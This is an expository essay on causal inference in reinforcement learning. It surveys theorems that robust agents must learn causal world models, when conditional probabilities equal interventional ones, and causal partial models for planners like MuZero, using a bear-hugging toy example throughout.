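*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent that must also cope with changes in its environment needs a causal model of everything that influences its reward. In the paper's setup, the agent makes a single decision after observing some of the environment's variables. Someone may intervene on any of the variables, observed or not, and the agent has to choose well in each altered environment.

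A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent has to decide in the dark whether to hug a bear. It knows the probability p that the bear is a teddy, and we want to learn p just by watching what it does. We tell it that we will leave the bear alone with probability m and otherwise swap it for a grizzly. The bear is then a teddy with probability pm, and the expected reward of hugging is

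pm × 1 + (1 − pm) × (−0.5) = 1.5pm − 0.5.

An optimal agent hugs if this is positive, that is, if m is greater than 1/(3p). If we vary m and see the agent switch at m = 2/3, then p must be 1/2. (If teddies are so rare that it never hugs, we can swap in teddies instead.)

The same method reveals causes. To find out whether the season affects which bears are around, we fix the season at spring, then at fall, and see whether the switching point moves. It moves only if the season influences the bears. A mere correlation would not move it, just as forcing the barometer's needle does not change the weather. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the intuition as an induction in which an agent that keeps control of its reward despite disturbances must know how the direct causes of the reward work, then how the causes of those causes work, and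 so on.

Richens and Everitt's first theorem shows that an optimal agent's choices are enough to identify the causal graph and all the probabilities upstream of the reward. Their second theorem shows that the choices of an agent with some regret, meaning a shortfall from the best achievable expected reward, identify an approximate model. This model may omit weak causal links, and its error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. A third theorem gives the converse, that anyone with the causal model can work out good policies for the altered environments.

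The assumptions are demanding:

- The agent must do well under every mixture of "local" interventions on every environment variable. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing its value or adding a constant.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place. Richens and Everitt point out that this makes the agent's task easier, so an agent that copes without being told needs at least as much knowledge. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) takes up the harder case of agents that observe only their own history and have to keep what they learn about the environment in memory.
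- No single policy is best in every version of the environment. Otherwise the agent could adapt without knowing anything.
- The result holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions need finely tuned numbers, as when a variable changes the spread of the reward but never its average, and so never affects the best choice.
- The decision must not influence the reward by way of the environment.

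The last assumption excludes most planning problems. Hugging a bear in the dark satisfies it, because the hug doesn't change what kind of bear it is, but visiting the forest doesn't, because the visit causes the meeting with the bear. Richens and Everitt say their theorems don't cover Markov decision processes in which actions affect the reward through the state, though they expected the theorems could be extended to them.

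The theorem also concerns the information in the agent's choices, not its thought process. An agent might satisfy it by looking up responses in a huge table, without ever performing a causal calculation. But if the training data leave the causal structure undetermined, no method of training on them can guarantee a table that gives this degree of robustness.

### Later results for sequential decisions

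*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose actions affect their environment, including sequential problems in which the agent sees only part of the state. A short paper on the same work, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), gives an algorithm for a single decision. The algorithm requires an agent that is optimal under every intervention, and it assumes we already know which variables directly affect the reward and which are the decision's immediate neighbors in the graph. It recovers the probabilities for every environment variable except those that the decision directly causes. In the forest example, it would not recover how the visit affects which bear the agent meets, which a planner needs to know.

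Another line of work asks what an agent must know to pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study Markov decision processes without a fixed reward, in which the agent sees the whole state. They offer the agent a choice between two bets. In forest terms, one bet wins if at most k of the next n visits turn up a teddy, and the other wins if more than k do. The value of k at which the agent changes its bet gives an estimate of the transition probability. If the agent's success rate on goals with up to n successive subgoals is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in an estimate of probability P is at most

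√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 1/2 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.1 for goals with 51 subgoals and 0.03 for goals with 501. An agent that cares only about the next step does not need this knowledge. Richens and colleagues prove that even its optimal choices may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

They also find that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose the state includes both the air pressure and a barometer reading. The transition probabilities give the chance of every combination of the two at the next step, but they don't show which one influences the other. Although an agent can pursue any goal with its usual actions without knowing the direction of influence, it needs that knowledge once somebody tampers with the barometer.

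Two papers relax the requirements on the agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that an agent that randomizes its choices must still learn its environment, although the guaranteed estimates are less precise. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes that the agent performs well on average, rather than on every goal, and concludes that its choices approximately reveal the interventional transition probability, p(s′ | s, do(a)).

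However, Nayebi's conclusion depends on the assumption that choosing an action in the environment amounts to an intervention, so that p(s′ | s, a) and p(s′ | s, do(a)) are nearly equal. The theorem itself recovers the ordinary conditional probability p(s′ | s, a), where s is the full state, and its causal interpretation comes from this assumption.

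## The view that ordinary conditioning is enough

Most work in reinforcement learning shares Nayebi's assumption, usually without mentioning it. The field's standard equations contain p(s′, r | s, a) and no do-operator, and programs built on them play video games and Go very well. Schulte and Poupart argue that this approach works because ordinary conditional probabilities already give the effects of actions in most settings where agents learn, so a planner rarely needs causal notation.

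### The lemma

Take any causal graph. Let A be the action, Y the outcome we want to predict and X a set of other variables whose values we know. If X includes every parent of A, then

p(y | x, a) = p(y | x, do(a)).

Schulte and Poupart prove this from the truncated factorization. Let u stand for the values of all the remaining variables. When A = a, the ordinary joint probability has one factor more than the interventional one, the probability of the action given its parents:

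p(u, y, x, a) = p(u, y, x | do(a)) · p(a | pa_A).

Write N(y) for the sum of this expression over u. The ordinary conditional is then

p(y | x, a) = N(y) / Σ N(y′),

where the sum on the bottom runs over all possible outcomes y′. Since X includes all the parents of A, fixing x also fixes pa_A. The extra factor is therefore the same number in every term, top and bottom, and it cancels. That leaves p(y, x | do(a)) / p(x | do(a)), which is p(y | x, do(a)). (If the extra factor is zero, the records contain no such cases and the ordinary conditional is undefined.)

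In the forest, the extra factor for hugging was 0.9 for a teddy and 0.1 for a grizzly. This factor cancels when predicting for one kind of bear, but not when averaging over both.

In a Markov decision process with a recorded state, the state is the only parent of the action, so p(s′, r | s, a) = p(s′, r | s, do(a)). The same holds for long-run values. The value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s and then following policy π satisfies the Bellman equation,

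Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′),

where γ is the weight on rewards one step later. The rewards and transitions on the right are the same with or without the do-operator, so the values are too.

For example, a planner could sort the 90/10 agent's visits by bear, then find the average reward for each bear and action and the share of visits with each bear. From these it can calculate that staying home earns more than either hugging every bear or looking first, and correctly choose to stay home without using any causal notation.

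The condition on X is stricter than it needs to be. X can leave out a cause of the action, as long as the action doesn't share that cause with the outcome. For example, when an agent explores at random, a random number generator affects its actions, and nobody records the generator's output. This does no harm because the generator influences the reward only through the action. Schulte and Poupart extend the lemma to allow hidden causes of this kind, provided that X contains no effects of the action.

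The lemma does not cover questions asked in hindsight, such as whether a pass would have worked given that a shot missed. The miss is evidence about the goalie, and using it to judge the pass requires a fuller causal model.

### When the learner has the policy's inputs

Applying the lemma requires knowing what the recorded actions depended on. Schulte and Poupart call a setting observation-equivalent if the behavior policy and the policy being learned use the same observations, even if the two policies respond to them very differently. In the published version, *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (2025), Schulte and Poupart instead ask whether the learner could execute the behavior policy. A learner that lacks one of that policy's inputs could not execute it.

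Online learning, in which an agent learns by acting in its environment, normally passes this test. The agent chose its actions based on its own observations, so it has access to those observations. This remains true if the agent explores at random or learns from experience that its earlier policies collected, since those policies had the same inputs.

People can be mistaken about what prompted their actions. Schulte and Poupart discuss Elias Bareinboim's example of a gambler whose choices depend on how drunk they are. If the gambler doesn't notice being drunk, drunkenness confounds their own experience. Schulte and Poupart reply that a program's interface defines its possible inputs, so a program that learns from its own actions is unlikely to have this problem.

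On-policy learning, which evaluates the same policy that produced the data, passes too, because a policy has the same inputs as itself.

Offline learning uses a fixed set of records, often of someone else's behavior. Ordinary conditioning is still enough if the records contain the full state. Schulte and Poupart's example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose training began with games between human masters. Go has no hidden information, so the program had the same view of the board as the players. However, the board doesn't show how good a player is. This doesn't affect predictions of the next position, but it can affect predictions of who wins. Strong players choose better moves and also play better afterward, so the share of games won after a move can overstate a weaker player's chance of winning with it.

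The remaining case is offline learning from records that omit some of the policy's inputs. Schulte and Poupart describe a self-driving car that learns from drone footage of human drivers. The drivers brake when they see the tail lights of the car ahead, but the footage doesn't show tail lights. Ortega and colleagues point out that observations often contain enough information to infer what the demonstrator knew, which reduces the problem. For instance, footage of the car ahead slowing down might make up for much of the missing information.

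### The injured player

The hockey example from the background section has the same structure as the driving example, with the player's health as the missing input. In the slides *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning*, Schulte and Poupart imagine a Vancouver Canucks coach who sees the Edmonton Oilers score on half of their close shots. The coach tells the Canucks to shoot whenever they are close, finds that they score only a quarter of the time, and concludes that the Canucks are worse players.

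The order makes injured players shoot too, and their shots never go in. Half of the players who get close are injured, so the success rate falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25. The two rates are equal for players whom the coach knows to be healthy, which is consistent with the lemma.

The error carries over into long-run values. Suppose a player who is close shoots half the time, regardless of health. After a shot the attack is over, and if the player doesn't shoot, the team keeps the puck near the goal half the time. If a shot scores with probability q, the value V of being close satisfies

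V = ½q + ½ × ½V, so V = ⅔q.

Schulte and Poupart get a value of 1/3 with the observed q of 1/2, and 1/6 with the correct q of 1/4.

The coach could not detect this mistake from the records. Schulte and Poupart also give a version of the example in which injured players still choose not to shoot, but would score as often as healthy ones if they did. The records of location, shots and goals are exactly the same in both versions, but in the second, a shot the coach orders scores half the time, so the coach's plan would have worked.

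This is a problem for anyone who defends ordinary conditioning because p(s′, r | s, a) is part of the definition of an MDP. The coach could define the state as "close" or "not close" and fill in a table of rewards that fits the records perfectly. Bareinboim and colleagues note more generally that several MDPs can fit the same data and recommend different decisions, unless one states how the data came about and what structure one assumes. The equations of an MDP hold for the real state, and saying that the recorded variables are the real state requires a causal assumption.

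### Actions as labels

There is another reason why reinforcement learning can often do without the do-operator. As the derivation section mentioned, control theory and reinforcement learning usually treat an action as a label that selects a distribution. Ortega and colleagues show what this does to an agent's beliefs. Let θ be something the agent can't see, and suppose the agent takes action a and observes o. If the action is a label, the agent's new belief is

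p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) · p(o | θ, a).

If the action is a random variable like any other, there is an extra factor:

p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) · p(a | θ) · p(o | θ, a).

With the extra factor, the action counts as evidence about θ. This makes sense if an expert who knew θ chose the action, but not if the agent chose it without knowing θ. An engineer who writes the first formula is treating the action as an intervention, even if they call it conditioning.

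Ortega and colleagues' demonstration uses five slot machines. One pays out 75 percent of the time and each of the others 25 percent. An expert who knows which machine is best plays it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. A program with a model of the expert's play then has to imitate the expert without knowing which machine is best.

If the program uses the second formula for its own choices, picking a machine multiplies the odds that this machine is best, compared with any one of the others, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A loss then divides the odds by three, so they end up twice as high as before the choice. In two of three sample runs of 20 rounds, the program mostly repeated a wrong choice. With the first formula, the choice itself leaves the odds unchanged and a loss divides them by three. The program had moved to the best machine by the end of all three runs.

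Whether conditioning is enough depends on what a program does when it conditions on an action. A conventional reinforcement learning program has no model of its own choices to condition on, but a program trained to predict whole records, including the actions in them, has one. Language models are trained this way, and Ortega and colleagues warn that they can wrongly treat their own earlier words as evidence about the world.

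### Models that predict every observation

The lemma also explains why some learned models can handle long plans. An autoregressive model predicts one observation at a time and adds each prediction to its inputs before making the next. In the forest example, it starts from "visit the forest", samples a bear, and then predicts the reward from that bear and the hug.

Let yₜ be the observation at step t, including any reward. Rezende and colleagues show that a perfectly trained model of this kind predicts the final observation under a fixed plan as

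p(y_T | s₀, do(a₀), do(a₁), …) = Σ ∏ₜ p(yₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

with t running from 1 to T and the sum covering all possible intermediate observations. There is no do-operator on the right. Each factor leaves out the actions from step t onward, because they come too late to affect yₜ. As for the earlier actions, the factor includes everything the agent had seen when it chose them, so their policy factors cancel just as in the lemma.

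Rezende and colleagues therefore list autoregressive models as "always" causally correct under changes of policy. This depends on their setup, in which the agent computes its internal state from the same observations the model receives. A model of the drone footage could predict every frame perfectly and still be wrong about the effect of braking, because the tail lights were not in its inputs.

The planner must also use the model correctly. Suppose the model simulates the 90/10 agent's choices as well as the bears, and the planner keeps only the simulated runs that end in a hug. About 90 percent of those runs contain teddies, so the average reward is again 0.85. To get 0.25, the planner has to run the model forward and insert the hug whichever bear appears. This procedure is the truncated factorization, carried out one step at a time. It removes the agent's policy from the calculation, which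 the planner has to do whether or not it uses do() notation.

### Why the bear agent still goes wrong

Rezende and colleagues show that a model trained on the forest agent's own experience can overestimate the value of the plan "visit the forest, then hug". This appears to contradict Schulte and Poupart's claim that conditional probabilities are causal in online learning, because the agent seems to meet every condition for safe conditioning. It learns online from its own actions and sees the full state.

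The two results concern different conditionals. The lemma covers p(r₂ | s₁, a₁), which includes the bear. The model in the forest example estimates p(r₂ | s₀, a₀, a₁), which leaves out the bear even though the agent saw it and chose its action accordingly. Rezende and colleagues call this a partial model because it omits some of the observations on which the policy acted.

A hockey player might keep a diary of locations, shots and goals but never write down injuries. The player knew about each injury at the time, but anyone who later estimates the chance of scoring from the diary alone, including the player, is in the same position as the coach.

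The lemma is thus a condition on the information a prediction actually uses, whereas observation-equivalence concerns only what the learner could use. Schulte and Poupart's formal results respect this distinction because they condition on the agent's observations at the moment of each action. The slogan that online learning is causal is too broad if taken to cover every conditional probability an agent might estimate from its experience.

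Rezende and colleagues' experiments with the option of staying home support this explanation. The partial model misled the agent only when the agent's search was deep enough to include a decision after the encounter with the bear. A shallower search needs only the value of the first action, which the lemma covers because the policy chose that action using only s₀.

The problem also appears in less artificial settings. Rezende and colleagues trained models on an agent that walked through a three-dimensional maze, where food appeared at random on the left or the right. A partial model that received only the agent's later actions predicted food too often, because a trained agent usually turns toward the food it sees. The action chunks that Li and colleagues study have the same problem, because a value for a whole chunk leaves out the states between its actions. The problem occurs whether or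 not the agent collected the data itself.

A defender of ordinary conditioning can reply that the designer should keep the missing observations in the model. This works in the forest, where the model only has to predict which of two bears will appear. But if the observations are images, the model has to generate a picture for every step of every plan it considers, mostly filled with details that don't affect the reward. Rezende and colleagues say that such models are slow and that the irrelevant detail makes their simulations highly variable. Designers use partial models to avoid these problems, so they need to know how little of the policy's input a model can keep and still be correct.

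## The view that planners should evaluate policies, not fixed action sequences

In the forest, hugging has an expected reward of 0.25 under the interventional conditional, and running has 0. Both numbers are correct, but an agent that looks at the bear before choosing earns 0.5 on average. No fixed sequence of actions earns that much, so a planner that compares only sequences undervalues the forest. Rezende and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that planning with do(a₀) and do(a₁) is causally correct but not optimal.

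The omission did no harm when staying home gave a reward of 0.6. If staying home gave 0.4 instead, a planner that compares fixed sequences would still stay home, because 0.4 is more than 0.25, but it would get 0.1 less reward than an agent that went to the forest and looked.

### Intervening on the policy

The remedy is to intervene on the rule that chooses the actions. Take the probability of a recorded run and replace the behavior policy π with a new policy ψ:

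p(s₀) · ψ(a₀ | s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · ψ(a₁ | s₁) · p(r₂ | s₁, a₁).

The transition and reward factors stay as they were. For a given first action, summing over the possible states and second actions gives the expected reward

V(ψ) = Σₛ₁ p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) Σₐ₁ ψ(a₁ | s₁) · r(s₁, a₁).

A policy ψ that hugs teddies and runs from grizzlies has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The intervention do(hug) is the special case in which ψ ignores the state and hugs every bear, and its expected reward is 0.25.

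Medicine has long needed this more general kind of intervention, because doctors adjust each treatment to the patient's response to the last one. Tian (2008), in *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans*, distinguishes "atomic" interventions, which fix an action's value, from "conditional" ones, which set it by a rule based on earlier observations, and "random" ones, which draw it from a chosen distribution. When the records contain all the relevant variables, the same method of replacing the action factors and keeping the rest gives the effect of each. James Robins published the resulting expression, known as the G-formula, in 1986.

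The best fixed action and the best policy differ only in the order of two operations:

best fixed action: maxₐ₁ Σₛ₁ p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · r(s₁, a₁) = 0.25

best policy: Σₛ₁ p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · maxₐ₁ r(s₁, a₁) = 0.5

The second value is never lower than the first, and the difference is the value of seeing the bear before acting. The difference is zero if one action is best in every state the agent might meet, or if the transition is deterministic, because the agent then knows in advance what it will see.

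In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) compare these two problems with several others that researchers have called "planning as inference". They find that the alternatives to maximizing over policies are adequate only in environments with little randomness. Finding the best action sequence is NP-hard in general, whereas the best policy for an ordinary MDP can be computed backward from the last step. The best last action in a given state doesn't depend on how the agent got there, but a fixed sequence has to use the same last action in every state, so the best action at each step depends on the actions chosen for the other steps.

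Policies are harder to evaluate from recorded data than fixed action sequences. Tian gives an example with two treatments and an observation between them. The records determine the effect of every fixed pair of treatments, but not the effect of a rule that chooses the second treatment based on the observation.

### Whether re-planning is enough

An agent that plans again after each observation will respond correctly to a bear once it has met one, even if its planner compares only fixed sequences. But its decision to enter the forest still depends on the value of a fixed sequence. If staying home has a value of 0.4, a re-planning agent that uses interventional values stays there and never observes whether the forest has a bear.

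Li and colleagues give conditions under which re-planning works well for programs that learn the values of action chunks. They score a stretch of recorded behavior by adding its rewards to the best value attainable afterward. This score must vary little within each source of data once the first action is known, and vary little over the data as a whole once the entire chunk is known. The forest fails the first condition badly, since the 90/10 agent's visits ended with anything from −0.5 to 1. The condition is more plausible in many robot tasks. For example, a demonstrator who has just picked up a cube will nearly always lift it next. Li and colleagues built a program that learns values for long chunks but trains its policy to output only the first part of each chunk. It beat earlier methods on the six hardest environments of OGBench, a benchmark for learning from fixed data.

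Some evidence on the other side comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy demonstrations. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) found that programs that committed to a chunk of actions did better than programs that chose each action from the latest state. One suggested reason is that small errors build up when a policy keeps reacting to its own mistakes, but this can't be the whole explanation, because a closed-loop policy that acted on randomly delayed observations did nearly as well as the chunks. The demonstrators' actions may also have depended on more than the current state, and a policy given only the current state can't reproduce that dependence. Changing the data to remove it narrowed the gap.

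These results don't contradict the inequality above, because it compares the best policy with the best sequence, and a learned policy can be far from the best one.

### The backdoor variable

To evaluate a policy that reacts to the bear, a model needs some information about the bear, but Rezende and colleagues show that a small amount can be enough.

Their method relies on a designer being able to inspect an artificial agent. Many programs first choose an intended action, z₁, and then, with a small probability ε, replace it with a random one to explore. The state affects the executed action only through the intention (s₁ → z₁ → a₁). This makes z₁ a backdoor variable, a recorded variable through which all of the confounder's influence on the action passes.

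Write m(z₁ | s₁) for the rule that forms the intention and π(a₁ | z₁) for the exploration step. After the first action, the rest of a recorded run has probability

p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · m(z₁ | s₁) · π(a₁ | z₁) · p(r₂ | s₁, a₁).

Now replace π(a₁ | z₁) with a new rule ψ(a₁ | z₁) and sum over the bears. The three factors that contain s₁ combine into two that don't:

Σₛ₁ p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · m(z₁ | s₁) · p(r₂ | s₁, a₁) = p(z₁ | s₀, a₀) · p(r₂ | s₀, a₀, z₁, a₁).

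This step works because, once we know the intention, the executed action tells us nothing more about the bear. The reward under the new rule is then

p(r₂ | s₀, a₀, ψ) = Σ_z₁ p(z₁ | s₀, a₀) Σₐ₁ ψ(a₁ | z₁) · p(r₂ | s₀, a₀, z₁, a₁).

For a fixed action, this reduces to the backdoor adjustment formula, which averages p(r₂ | s₀, a₀, z₁, a₁) over the intentions. We can estimate every term on the right-hand side from records of intentions, actions and rewards. The observational conditional averages the same reward predictions, but weights each intention by how often it accompanied the action.

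### The bear example with intentions

Suppose the 90/10 agent's mistakes lie in its intentions. It intends to hug 90 percent of teddies and 10 percent of grizzlies, and a little random exploration then occasionally changes what it does. The model learns the following:

| Intended action | Share of visits | Teddies among these visits | Reward for hugging | Reward for running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
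| Hug | 50% | 90% | 0.85 | 0 |
| Run | 50% | 10% | −0.35 | 0 |

(The model never sees the column about teddies. It learns only the average rewards.)

Always hugging, regardless of the intention, is worth 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × (−0.35) = 0.25, so the model recovers the interventional value without any record of the bears. Following the intention is worth 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.425, the most that any rule based on the intention can achieve. Staying home is worth 0.6, so the planner correctly stays home. If staying home were worth only 0.4, the planner would correctly go to the forest.

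If the agent's mistakes came from exploration instead, its intentions would always be right, so they would identify the bear exactly. Following them would be worth 0.5.

The −0.35 in the table comes entirely from visits on which the agent intended to run but exploration made it hug. Without exploration, there would be no such visits and the model would have no data for estimating this value. Rezende and colleagues therefore require some exploration, so that every action sometimes follows every intention.

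They also consider reweighting the records, giving each visit the weight ψ(a₁ | z₁)/π(a₁ | z₁). This is mathematically sound, but the designer has to refit the model for every new policy, and a few unusual visits can dominate the result. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, an agent that intends to run will hug instead 5 percent of the time because of exploration, so evaluating a policy of always hugging would give each of those visits a weight of 20.

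### Simulating longer plans

For plans of many steps, Rezende and colleagues train a neural network that they call a causal partial model. It keeps an internal summary, hₜ, and learns two things from it: the distribution of the next backdoor variable, p(zₜ | hₜ), and the distribution of whatever the planner wants to predict, such as the reward. A simulation under a new policy then runs as follows:

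1. Compute the first summary, h₁, from the agent's current state and first action.
2. Predict the reward from the summary.
3. Draw a value of zₜ from p(zₜ | hₜ).
4. Let the new policy choose an action, given the summary and zₜ.
5. Update the summary with zₜ and the action, and go back to step 2.

The observational model has no third step. It updates its summary using only the action, so it has to treat the action as evidence about what the agent saw.

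The designer can choose any stage of the agent's computation as z, provided that all influence of the state on the action passes through it. The choice affects how good a policy the planner can find:

| Backdoor variable | What it reveals about the 90/10 agent's bear | Best value the planner can find in the forest | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended action | Teddy with probability 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.425 | Carries little information |
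| Probabilities the policy gives each action | Which bear it is | 0.5 | No help if two states produce the same probabilities |
| The agent's whole internal state | Which bear it is | 0.5 | Large, slow to generate and full of irrelevant detail |

The action probabilities do better than the intention here because the agent has a 0.9 chance of hugging one bear and a 0.1 chance of hugging the other, so either probability is enough to identify the bear. The intention is a single draw from those probabilities. But with the intention, a search has to consider only as many values of z as there are actions, however complicated the environment looks.

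Rezende and colleagues also suggest adding a few extra bits to the intention, for instance from a heavily shrunken copy of the image. They also suggest sorting the observations into clusters and using the cluster's number, but warn that this isn't guaranteed to work because the policy may react to details the clusters leave out.

### What such a model can evaluate

A causal partial model can evaluate any policy that chooses actions based on the starting state, the earlier actions and the values of z so far. These policies include the behavior policy and every fixed action sequence, since a policy can ignore z. The best policy the planner finds in an accurate model is therefore at least as good as the behavior policy and any fixed sequence.

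It cannot evaluate a policy that reacts to something z leaves out. Suppose some grizzlies are tame and wear a collar, but the agent has always intended to run from all grizzlies. The intention is the same with or without a collar, so the model can't predict the reward for hugging only the collared ones. A model that generates full observations could predict it.

The model stays accurate if the agent explores more or less, because that changes only the step from intention to action. But if the agent starts forming its intentions differently, p(zₜ | hₜ) is out of date and the designer has to retrain the model. Rezende and colleagues expect planning and retraining to alternate. In the forest, an agent that also searches after it meets the bear will learn to hug teddies and run from grizzlies. A model retrained on the improved agent's intentions will then assign the forest a value of 0.5.

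### How the repaired models performed

Rezende and colleagues first compared the two kinds of model without training either. They generated 500 random policies for the forest and calculated what a perfectly trained model of each kind would learn from each policy, along with the value of the best plan in that model. The better the behavior policy, the more the observational model overestimated the reward its plan would get. In the model with intended actions, the best plan's predicted value was always at least as high as the behavior policy's actual reward, and the agent could always achieve that predicted value.

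The observational model was too pessimistic when the behavior policy was bad. Take an agent that intends to hug 10 percent of teddies and 90 percent of grizzlies. The observational value of hugging is −0.35, so the best plan seems to be running, for a reward of 0. The model with intentions finds that hugging whenever the agent means to run earns 0.425. (To collect this, the agent has to go on forming its bad intentions and do the opposite.)

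They repeated the calculation with the option of staying home for 0.6. The model with intentions chose to stay home for every policy.

The next tests used models that neural networks had learned from data. On the version with the option of staying home, Rezende and colleagues searched over three levels: a choice of action, a chance event and another choice. Models with intended actions, clustered action probabilities or clustered observations all solved the task, and only the observational model failed.

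In another experiment, new policies learned entirely from simulated experience inside a model. The recorded agent had gone to the forest half the time and, once there, responded correctly to 90 percent of bears. Over 50 runs, the policy trained in the observational model had an expected reward above 0.6 but received less. The policy trained in the model with intentions had expected and actual rewards of 0.6.

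MiniPacman, a small version of the arcade game with randomly moving ghosts, was a harder test because nobody designed it to expose this problem. All the models learned from the same pretrained policy, so differences in exploration could not affect the comparison. The observational model led to visibly lower scores with both search methods that Rezende and colleagues tried. With the causal partial model, Monte Carlo tree search, one of the two methods, found a much better policy than the one that produced the data. This is the best evidence in the paper that the error matters outside toy problems, although it comes from a single game.

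Rezende and colleagues used the three-dimensional maze, where food appears at random on one side or the other, to test whether a model's simulated futures were realistic. They used the policy's action probabilities as z. They showed each model three frames, supplied the agent's real later actions and counted how often food appeared in the simulated images. Food should appear about half the time, because nothing in the first three frames shows where it is. The causal partial model matched this rate, but the observational model did not. When they also supplied the real values of z, the causal partial model generated food consistently, which is also correct because the agent's action probabilities reveal where it has seen food.

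Later in training, the causal partial model also became too optimistic. By then the agent's policy was nearly deterministic, so the records contained hardly any cases in which the action differed from what z predicted. Rezende and colleagues say that continued random exploration avoids this. This requires the agent to keep making some choices it considers wrong, which may be harmful outside a simulation.

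### Why MuZero suffered less than expected

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which predicts only what its search uses: rewards, values and its own likely actions. Its model updates a summary with each action and never generates an observation, so it is an observational partial model. But MuZero also learns a correct value for the first action alone, which partly protects it in random environments.

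Rezende and colleagues found further reasons by examining its search trees. MuZero's search favors actions that its learned policy considers likely, so it spends little effort on a misleading branch unless the action leading there is the most likely one. In the forest, hugging is the most likely action for a competent agent only if teddies are in the majority. Rezende and colleagues accordingly made 55 percent of the bears teddies when they tested this kind of search. (Looking first is then worth 0.55, so staying home is still best.)

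Adding chance events to the search tree also helped, even when the observational model ignored their outcomes. The extra branches made the search shallower, so it relied more on the correct value of the first action.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) independently supports the point about likely actions. The researchers trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the model's predictions for short action sequences with the rewards those sequences produced. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the larger the error. When they removed the search's preference for likely actions, planning with the learned model failed completely in two of the three environments.

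All three environments were deterministic, so confounding could not have caused these errors. They arose because the training data contained few unusual sequences. But the preference for likely actions should also help with confounding, since the gap between the observational and interventional values tends to be largest for sequences that the agent rarely produces. He and colleagues conclude that the model's inaccuracy on unfamiliar policies limits how much MuZero can improve its policy by planning, although this preference reduces the problem.

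### Later planners for random environments

Stochastic MuZero, a DeepMind successor to MuZero, includes chance events in its model. As *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) describes, the model first predicts an "afterstate", the situation after the agent's action but before any chance event. It then predicts the possible chance outcomes, each of which leads to a new state where the agent chooses again. In 2048, a puzzle in which a random tile appears after every move, the program averaged about 510,000 points, comparable to other learning programs. The method remains in use, and *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes a related method that also alternates between decisions and chance events.

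In the forest, the afterstate would be "in the forest, bear not yet seen", and the chance outcome would be which bear appears. The planner could then choose a separate action for each bear, value the forest at 0.5 and stay home. Rezende and colleagues searched the same tree, but with the intention in place of a learned code for the chance outcome. By their argument, the code has to capture everything the behavior policy reacted to. Otherwise, the actions would again be evidence about whatever the code missed.

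Random environments cause another training problem, unrelated to confounding. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan et al., 2025) analyzes MuZero's training method, which compares the value of a simulated future with the value of the real one. Suppose that meeting a teddy is worth 1 and meeting a grizzly is worth 0. A perfect model simulates each bear half the time, but its simulated bear matches the real one only half the time, so its average squared error is 0.5. Training therefore favors a model that always predicts an imaginary blend of the two, worth 0.5, because its average squared error is only 0.25.

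The blend gives the correct value for visiting the forest, but it gives a planner no particular bear to react to. Voelcker and colleagues prove more generally that a deterministic model can be good enough to predict values one step ahead, even in a random environment. They correct the training by subtracting the variance of the model's own simulated values. In this example the variance is 0.25, and subtracting it makes the two models equally good. In their experiments, random models led to better performance than deterministic ones in some environments.

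*λ-models* (2023), an earlier paper, also found that MuZero's way of learning the model and the values together is biased in random environments, even if the true environment is among the models it could learn. It notes that almost all common reinforcement learning benchmarks are deterministic. This may be why both kinds of error have received little attention.

### Inference over policies

If planners should evaluate policies, perhaps their uncertainty should also be over policies. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) treats planning as Bayesian inference in which the policy is the unknown. Each deterministic policy ψ has probability proportional to exp(J(ψ)), where J(ψ) is its expected return, and the agent acts by sampling a policy from this distribution.

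The forest has four deterministic policies:

| Response to a teddy | Response to a grizzly | Expected reward | Probability | Probability if rewards are 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hug | Run | 0.5 | 35% | 92% |
| Hug | Hug | 0.25 | 27% | 8% |
| Run | Run | 0 | 21% | 0.6% |
| Run | Hug | −0.25 | 17% | 0.05% |

Tolpin's proposal ranks policies by expected return, as the usual objective does, because it averages over the environment's randomness before taking the exponential. Methods that infer actions from an assumed success exponentiate first, which favors gambles. Under those methods, looking first, which yields 1 or 0 with equal probability, would score 0.5 × e¹ + 0.5 × e⁰, or about 1.86, and beat the certain 0.6 at home, which scores e^0.6, or about 1.82. In Tolpin's order, looking first scores only e^0.5, or about 1.65, so home wins. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues also exponentiate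 first, but their formula includes an adjustable risk parameter, and they recover the usual objective by letting it shrink to zero.

Tolpin's method also avoids treating an action as evidence about the state, the mistake that makes the observational conditional unreliable. It does this by sampling states and actions forward from the environment and the policy, and never conditioning on them.

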